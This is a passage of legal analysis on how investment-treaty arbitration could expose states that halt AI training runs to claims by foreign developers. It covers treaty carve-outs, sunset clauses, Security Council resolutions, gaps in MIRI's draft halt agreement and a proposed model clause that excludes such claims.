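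The tribunal should compensate only for the loss the breach caused. If the state was entitled to stop the training run but then delayed the restart for six months without a good reason, the developer should recover for those six months. If the breach was a failure to hold a hearing, and the regulator would have made the same decision after one, the developer might recover almost nothing. But tribunals do not always separate losses this way. Windstream recovered the full value of its project, less its deposit, even though the moratorium itself was lawful.

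Successful treaty claimants win an average of 35% of what they claim. At that rate, a developer that won would be awarded about $660 million of the $1.89 billion. The state would probably pay. An ICSID study of awards issued through 2021, cited by Quinn Emanuel, found that states had paid or settled about 90% of the damages awards whose outcome was known.

### The most and least exposed halts

A foreign developer would be most likely to win if the halt order applied to it alone and came after a minister had promised in writing that it could train models at the site. In this case, the regulator would also keep its test results secret, let a domestic competitor continue a similar run, set no conditions for restarting, and order the developer to delete its checkpoints. Under most treaties, the state might then have to pay even if the danger were real.

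A halt would be least vulnerable to an investor's claim if it followed a law that parliament had passed before the developer invested. The law would apply to domestic developers too, and would define the trigger specifically enough for a company to test its own models against it. Officials who wanted to attract data centres would offer land, electricity or tax relief without promising that training would stay legal. During the halt, the developer could keep its checkpoints and use its chips for other work. The regulator would give its reasons, let an independent body review them within weeks, and lift the halt on a fixed date unless new evidence justified extending it.

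Some of these features could make a halt less effective. A fixed end date protects the developer from indefinite delay, but a dangerous run could resume if the regulator missed the deadline. The choice of trigger involves a similar compromise. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research to rules based on what a model can do. Computing power is easier to measure, so the developer would have less to dispute. But such a limit would also stop harmless projects, whose owners could call it disproportionate.

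A government can also pay the investor up front. The United Kingdom gave CGN, a Chinese state-owned nuclear company, £100 million when it excluded CGN from the Sizewell nuclear project. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Turning up the heat on tech investors* (2024) suggests that this payment may have avoided an unlawful expropriation. To do the same for an unfinished training run, the government and the developer would have to agree on a fair market value before anyone knew how good the model would be.

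## How a halt agreement could exclude investor claims

Governments that agree to halt AI training could also agree to bar their investors from bringing treaty claims over it. States have already limited such claims over tobacco and fossil fuels, and most EU members have ended the investment treaties between them. But a halt agreement cannot bar claims by investors whose home state has not joined it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, contains a full draft of a halt treaty, which has no clause on investors' claims.

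### Carve-outs for tobacco and fossil fuels

A carve-out removes a class of measures or sectors from a treaty's protections or from arbitration. The *Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2016), a trade agreement that twelve Pacific countries signed, has one for tobacco. Article 29.5 lets a government deny investor-state arbitration to anyone who challenges its tobacco control measures. The government can do this in advance or after an investor files a claim, and the tribunal must then dismiss the claim. The United States left before the agreement took effect, but the other eleven countries kept the clause in the version that entered into force in 2018.

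The definition of a tobacco control measure covers the production, sale, packaging and use of tobacco products, as well as inspections and record-keeping. It excludes measures on tobacco leaf that no manufacturer yet holds, so a leaf grower may still be able to bring a claim. A carve-out for AI would need to be defined with similar care. If it covered only orders to stop training, a data-centre owner could still challenge an order to move its chips or switch them off.

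Article 29.5 blocks the investor's claim, but PHCC, a New Zealand public health organisation, points out that the agreement's rules on expropriation and fair treatment still apply to tobacco measures. The investor's home government can still bring a claim against the host state. The clause also applies only if the host government chooses to use it, so a company or its home government can press the host government not to.

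The tobacco clause also applies only to claims under the Trans-Pacific Partnership. It would not have stopped Philip Morris's claim against Australia, because the company brought it under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong, which never joined the partnership. A host state may have dozens of other treaties, and a carve-out in one does not change the rest.

The members of the Energy Charter Treaty approved a modernised text in December 2024 that lets each member stop protecting fossil fuel investments on its territory. The European Union and the United Kingdom had chosen this option during the negotiations, but both decided to leave the treaty anyway. Under the exclusion they had chosen, most fossil fuel investments made after 15 August 2023 would have no protection, while older ones would keep it for ten years after the changes took effect.

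A ten-year transition is reasonable for a gas field but would make a carve-out nearly useless for AI. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a data centre's existing chips would be protected for the rest of their working lives.

### Leaving a treaty, alone or together

A state can leave the Energy Charter Treaty with a year's notice, but a sunset clause protects existing investments for another 20 years. Italy, for example, remains open to claims over such investments until 2036. Bilateral treaties have similar clauses. Mehranvar (2026), in *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms*, puts the usual period after a unilateral exit at 10 to 20 years. A government that left its treaties because of an AI emergency would end protection for future data centres, but those already built would stay protected until long after the emergency.

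States that end a treaty together can also end its sunset clause. In May 2020, after the EU court's Achmea ruling, 23 EU member states signed an agreement to end about 130 investment treaties between them. The agreement cancelled the sunset clauses in those treaties and in older ones they had already terminated. Mehranvar, a researcher at the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment who wants to end investor-state arbitration, recommends the agreement as a model for other groups of states. She also advises governments to declare that a sunset clause no longer covers measures taken after termination, in case a tribunal tries to revive it.

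The 2020 agreement was less effective against arbitrations that had already begun. It offered the investors in those cases a settlement procedure and access to national courts, but several tribunals continued to hear the cases. Under the ICSID Convention, neither side can unilaterally withdraw its consent to arbitration once the investor has filed a claim. An exclusion for AI halts should therefore take effect before any government orders a halt, because an investor could otherwise file a claim before the exclusion applies.

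Ending whole treaties would also remove protection from investments unrelated to AI, such as hotels and wind farms. Mehranvar would welcome this. She notes that South Africa, India, Indonesia, Ecuador and Bolivia have already ended most or all of their treaties that allow investor claims. Governments that want to keep their treaties could amend many of them at once for a single purpose. Tax officials have done this since 2018 through a multilateral convention that modifies well over a thousand bilateral tax treaties. The convention changes a bilateral treaty only if both governments have listed it.

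### Joint interpretations and priority clauses

Governments can also issue a joint interpretation of a treaty instead of amending it. The NAFTA governments did this in 2001 with a statement on fair and equitable treatment, which bound tribunals in cases already under way. States in a halt agreement could declare that halting AI training under the agreement is not expropriation, and that no developer can legitimately expect an exemption. A joint interpretation can be quick because it usually does not need parliamentary approval.

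The main risk is that a tribunal will decide that the interpretation is really an amendment. The tribunal in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* thought the 2001 statement looked more like an amendment, but applied it anyway. Most older treaties, unlike NAFTA, do not make such statements binding. The general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties require a tribunal to take a joint interpretation into account but allow it to disagree.

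All parties to the treaty also need to agree. In January 2019, most EU governments declared that investors from one member state could not use the Energy Charter Treaty against another member state. Italy asked the tribunal in *Eskosol v. Italy* to end the case on that basis. The tribunal refused, partly because the treaty had many other members and could not mean different things for different groups of members.

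A priority clause gives one treaty precedence over another. The Trans-Pacific Partnership has one for tax conventions, which prevail over the trade agreement "to the extent of the inconsistency". NAFTA had one for several environmental treaties, including the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, but a state with several equally effective ways to comply with such a treaty had to choose the one least inconsistent with NAFTA.

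In *S.D. Myers*, Canada cited the Basel Convention to defend its ban on exporting a toxic waste. The tribunal replied that the United States had not ratified the convention and that, even if the convention had applied, Canada would have had to choose the means most consistent with open trade. If a halt agreement included the same condition, a developer could argue that disconnecting its training run from the internet would have worked as well as stopping it.

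A clause that gives the halt agreement priority where it is inconsistent with an investment treaty would not by itself exclude investor claims. The halt agreement would require a state to stop a training run, and the investment treaty might require it to compensate the developer. These duties are consistent, because the state can stop the run and pay. To exclude the claim, the clause has to bar investors from bringing one or receiving compensation.

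The earlier treaty may also have a priority clause that favours investors. Under Article 16 of the Energy Charter Treaty, a later agreement on the same subject cannot reduce an investor's protection. The tribunal in Vattenfall's case relied on this article when it rejected Germany's objection based on EU law. A halt agreement would have to override such clauses expressly, and the override would work only between states that have joined the agreement.

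### Why outsiders keep their claims

Suppose the United States and South Korea join a halt agreement and Switzerland does not. South Korea has investment agreements with the United States and Switzerland that allow investors to bring arbitration claims. An American company and a Swiss company each own a data centre near Seoul, and South Korea stops both companies from training models there.

Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, if everyone in an earlier treaty has joined a later one on the same subject, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one. South Korea and the United States have joined both treaties, so an exclusion in the halt agreement would bar the American company's claim. Switzerland has not joined the halt agreement, so its investment agreement with South Korea still applies. The Swiss company therefore keeps its claim, even though South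 Korea had promised the United States that it would order the halt.

This rule protects states from losing rights through agreements they never signed. Without it, two governments could cancel their debts to a third by signing a treaty with each other.

Even for the American company, South Korea should not rely on Article 30 alone, because tribunals have read "the same subject" narrowly. In *Eastern Sugar v. Czech Republic* (2007), a tribunal held that EU law and an investment treaty covered different subjects, although both protect foreign investors. A tribunal could more easily reach that conclusion about a treaty on AI safety. Express wording avoids the argument, because the two governments would be changing their investment agreement directly.

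Under Article 59, a later treaty can end an earlier one completely. All parties to the earlier treaty must have joined the later one, and either they must have intended it to take over the whole subject or the two treaties must be too incompatible to apply together. A halt agreement would rarely meet this test, because an investment treaty can still protect factories and banks during an AI halt.

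Article 41 applies when only some members of a larger treaty want to change it. All members of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, for example, must agree to amend it, so one country that opposed a halt could block an amendment. Article 41 would let the others change the treaty among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it. They must notify the remaining members, leave those members' rights intact, and not undermine the treaty's basic purpose. Australia and New Zealand have already agreed by exchange of letters that their investors will not use the partnership's arbitration procedure against each other, though investors from the other members still can.

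### What a Security Council decision would add

The United Nations Security Council can bind states that have not joined a halt agreement. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can order all UN members to act, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter their duty to comply prevails over their obligations under other treaties. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in a 1992 interim decision on the Lockerbie bombing, when it held that a Security Council resolution took priority over an aviation treaty Libya had relied on.

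If the Security Council ordered a halt to large training runs, Switzerland could no longer object to South Korea's compliance. However, Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority only when they conflict with other treaty obligations, and South Korea could both stop a run and compensate the investor. The resolution would therefore need to address compensation too.

The UN Security Council has barred legal claims before. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed a trade embargo that forced foreign suppliers to break their contracts with Iraqi buyers. In Resolution 687 of 1991, it required all states to ensure that Iraq, and people or companies there, could not bring claims over contracts that the embargo had affected. A resolution on AI could bar claims by developers in similar terms, but it would go further by protecting governments from foreign investors, whereas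 Resolution 687 protected companies from claims by the country under sanctions.

Any of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution, so China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States would all have to support a halt or at least tolerate it. National and regional courts may also resist applying the resolution. In the *Kadi* case in 2008, the EU's Court of Justice struck down European rules that froze a Saudi businessman's assets on the Security Council's orders, because he had not had a fair chance to defend himself. Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties, but the court was applying what it regarded as the EU's own constitutional principles.

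A Security Council order would also help under treaties with a security exception like that of the *Trans-Pacific Partnership*, which covers measures that a state considers necessary to fulfil its "obligations with respect to the maintenance or restoration of international peace or security". A state obeying the Council would clearly qualify. A state carrying out a halt agreement could argue that it had such obligations too, especially if the agreement's preamble called AI a threat to peace. One draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has similar language in its preamble, which compares the risks of AI to nuclear war and refers to safeguarding international peace and security. But a tribunal might hold that the exception covers only obligations under the UN Charter.

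### Claims that do not depend on a treaty

Some domestic investment laws also let investors start arbitration, and 39 of the known cases UNCTAD counted relied on such a law alone. For example, two Norwegian solar investors filed claims worth $400 million under Honduras's 2011 investment law after a new electricity law led the state utility to seek lower prices.

Some national investment laws contain an offer to arbitrate with investors. This mainly affects developing countries, which have been the respondents in nine out of ten cases brought under such laws. Officials may not know the offer exists, and UNCTAD warns that some of these clauses are so ambiguous that it is hard to tell whether the state meant to consent. A halt agreement should therefore require its members to check their investment laws. A state that finds such an offer can remove it by amending the law before an investor accepts.

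Contracts are harder to change. A government that wants a large data centre may sign a contract with its owner that sends disputes to commercial arbitration and freezes the law governing the project. A treaty between governments does not amend that contract, because the company is not a party to the treaty. The government would have to renegotiate the contract, override it by statute if its law allows, or pay the company. It is better for the contract to state from the start that the company bears the cost of any halt required by an international agreement.

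Constitutional property rights would survive too. The US Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Germany's Constitutional Court required a remedy for lost nuclear quotas without applying any investment treaty. A halt agreement could limit foreign investors' additional remedies, but each country would still have to meet its own constitutional standard.

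An investor might also sue its home state for signing away its claim. In 1981 the United States ended the Iranian hostage crisis partly by moving American companies' lawsuits against Iran from American courts to a new tribunal in The Hague. The US Supreme Court upheld this in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, but left open whether a company could demand compensation from the American government for the loss of its lawsuit. Governments therefore have a precedent for settling their companies' claims in a crisis, though the American companies could still pursue theirs at the tribunal.

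### What the AI treaty drafts provide

MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits. Article XI lets governments raise disputes with each other and then with the coalition's Executive Council. Investors have no role in that procedure, and no clause gives the agreement priority over investment treaties.

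The draft mentions compensation in two places. In a note on bringing AI chips into monitored data centres, Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property in exchange for payment. In an appendix, they propose that governments buy chips from owners or offer cheap electricity to those who move them. These payments would cover the hardware but not the income lost from an unfinished model.

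Several of the draft's provisions would expose a host state to larger claims than the 18-month halt in the invented case:

- The halt has no end date and might last for decades, so a state could not easily defend it as temporary.
- If inspectors cannot verify how a data centre uses its chips, the owner must switch them off. It could then no longer earn money by running finished models.
- A state that leaves the agreement must first give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. A foreign owner would lose its equipment because the host government had decided to leave.

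The draft also allows only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. It leaves unclear how this applies to a private company from a non-member state that already has a data centre in a member state. If South Korea forced the Swiss company to sell its chips but let American and Korean companies keep theirs, the company would have a strong discrimination complaint, and Switzerland's treaty would still protect it.

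The missing clause would not matter much at first, because the United States and China, the first two members under the draft, have no investment treaty with each other that lets investors bring claims. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition with these two members to attract nearly every other state, partly through access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, through sanctions. If they are right, few investors would remain outside the coalition. But each new member would add its own investment treaties, which the agreement would not address.

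The lack of an investor clause is understandable in an early draft. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the text as an example of a possible agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to spread its contents over several treaties. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". Governments could put an investor clause in a separate protocol, but they would need it ready when the halt begins.

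The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council amend the agreement by consensus, without a vote of the other members. The United States and China could therefore try to add an exclusion of investor claims later. But a tribunal might doubt that they could change a treaty between two other members, say South Korea and Singapore. Each member's consent would be much clearer if the exclusion were in the original text.

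### Whether to exclude every claim

The best argument for excluding every claim is that a joint halt depends on all its members acting quickly. A finance ministry that fears a billion-dollar award might delay an order until its lawyers have approved it, and the danger from the training run would extend beyond that country. An exclusion also treats foreign and domestic developers alike. If their governments have agreed that training is too dangerous to continue, it is hard to see why foreign owners should be paid for stopping when domestic owners are not.

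The objection to a full exclusion of investor claims is that some halts will be dishonest. A government could cite the agreement to stop a foreign developer's training run that was well below the limit, then let a national company rent the idle chips cheaply. The developer would have no treaty claim, even though investment treaties exist to deal with this kind of case.

Mehranvar argues that investors would still have enough protection without arbitration. They could sue in the host state's courts or buy political risk insurance from private companies or the World Bank's insurance agency, which issued more than $8 billion in new guarantees in its 2024 financial year. As a last resort, their home government could bring a claim on their behalf.

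These alternatives would protect investors less in an AI halt than Mehranvar suggests. Courts in some countries will not rule against the government on a matter of national security. An insurer that expects a halt will charge more or refuse to cover it. Mehranvar would also limit claims by an investor's home state to direct expropriation without compensation and the worst denials of justice, so a discriminatory order that left the developer owning its chips might not qualify.

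As a compromise, the two governments could decide together which claims may proceed. The Trans-Pacific Partnership does this for taxes. An investor that considers a tax an expropriation must first refer the question to the tax authorities of its home state and the host state. If both agree within six months that the tax is not an expropriation, the investor cannot bring an expropriation claim. If they disagree or do nothing, the claim can go ahead.

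Under the 2015 trade agreement between China and Australia, a government facing an investor's claim can issue a notice that its measure served public welfare, which starts 90 days of talks between the two states. For an AI halt, safety agencies could decide whether the order was needed to comply with the halt agreement. This would stop weak claims at little expense. However, officials who negotiated the halt would be judging their own policy, and the investor's home government might give up a strong claim in exchange for a concession on another issue.

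Governments could instead allow claims but limit compensation to sunk costs. In the invented case, this would cap the award at $600 million rather than about $1.89 billion. The limit would also make the most a government might have to pay much easier to predict, because the parties would no longer argue about what an unfinished model might have earned.

A sunk-cost limit could also encourage a developer that expected a halt to spend heavily beforehand, since the state would have to repay the money. The agreement could prevent this by excluding spending after a cut-off date, such as the day governments published the draft text. The limit would also give too little protection against a dishonest government, which could stop a promising foreign project, repay its costs, and keep the market for a national company.

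The third option is a common compensation fund. Its main advantage is that the country with the most data centres would not bear most of the cost of a halt that protects everyone. Richer countries contribute to a fund of this kind under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their production of chlorofluorocarbons in stages. It paid them as production fell, which gave each country a reason to keep to its schedule.

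That fund was designed to help developing countries, and it generally did not pay for the share of a plant owned by companies from richer countries. An AI fund would mostly pay large technology companies and their shareholders, which voters may find harder to accept. Governments would also have to agree on who contributes. They could charge developers a levy on large training runs before any halt, so that the industry finances its own compensation.

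These options can be combined. The case for excluding claims is strongest for orders that really carry out the agreement, while the case for keeping a remedy is strongest for orders for which it is only a pretext. An independent panel could tell the two apart more credibly than the governments could, if it decides quickly and the halt continues in the meantime.

### A model clause

The following clause is this reference's own draft, not the text of any existing treaty.

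> 1. An investor of one Party may not bring a claim against another Party over a halt measure, or receive compensation for the measure, under any investment treaty or investment law. This rule prevails over sunset clauses, most-favoured-nation clauses and clauses that preserve more favourable treatment for investors.
>
> 2. A halt measure is a measure that a Party needs to carry out the training limits or chip controls in this Agreement. It must treat domestic and foreign developers alike unless they pose different risks.
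>
> 3. An investor may ask a panel of three experts, none of them from its home state or the host state, to decide whether a measure is a halt measure. The panel shall decide within 90 days, and the measure stays in force until then. If the panel decides that the measure is not a halt measure, paragraph 1 does not apply.
>
> 4. Before joining this Agreement, each Party shall withdraw any consent in its domestic law to arbitrate claims over halt measures.
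>
> 5. If a tribunal orders a Party to compensate an investor of a non-Party for a halt measure, all Parties shall share the cost in proportion to their national income.

The clause's first paragraph bars compensation as well as claims, which avoids the problem with ordinary priority clauses. The panel can restore access to arbitration for an investor harmed by a dishonest halt. The panel would have to see the regulator's test results, so the agreement would need rules to keep them secret. The clause does not remove contractual or constitutional rights, because a treaty cannot reliably do so.

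The American company with a data centre near Seoul could not bring a claim over a halt ordered in good faith, but the Swiss company could, because Switzerland has not accepted the clause. South Korea would have to answer the Swiss claim with its ordinary defences rather than the halt agreement. Those defences, such as police powers and any security exception in its agreement with Switzerland, might well succeed.

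If the Swiss company won, paragraph 5 would protect South Korea without taking anything from Switzerland. Suppose the tribunal awarded $660 million and South Korea accounted for 5% of the members' combined national income. South Korea would pay $33 million and the other members the rest. The other members would want a right to take part in the defence, since South Korea would have little reason to spend much on lawyers when it owed only 5% of any award.

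If the American company put a Swiss company between itself and its Korean subsidiary after governments had published the draft halt agreement, South Korea could argue that this was an abuse of process. That argument would not work against a Swiss fund that had owned a fifth of the Korean subsidiary for years. If its treaty allowed such claims, the fund could claim for the fall in the value of its shares, even though the American majority owner could not.

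Switzerland could close most of this gap by accepting paragraph 1 in a separate protocol without joining the halt, but it would probably want something in return. MIRI's draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. An exception for Switzerland might persuade it to sign the protocol, but would also weaken the halt.
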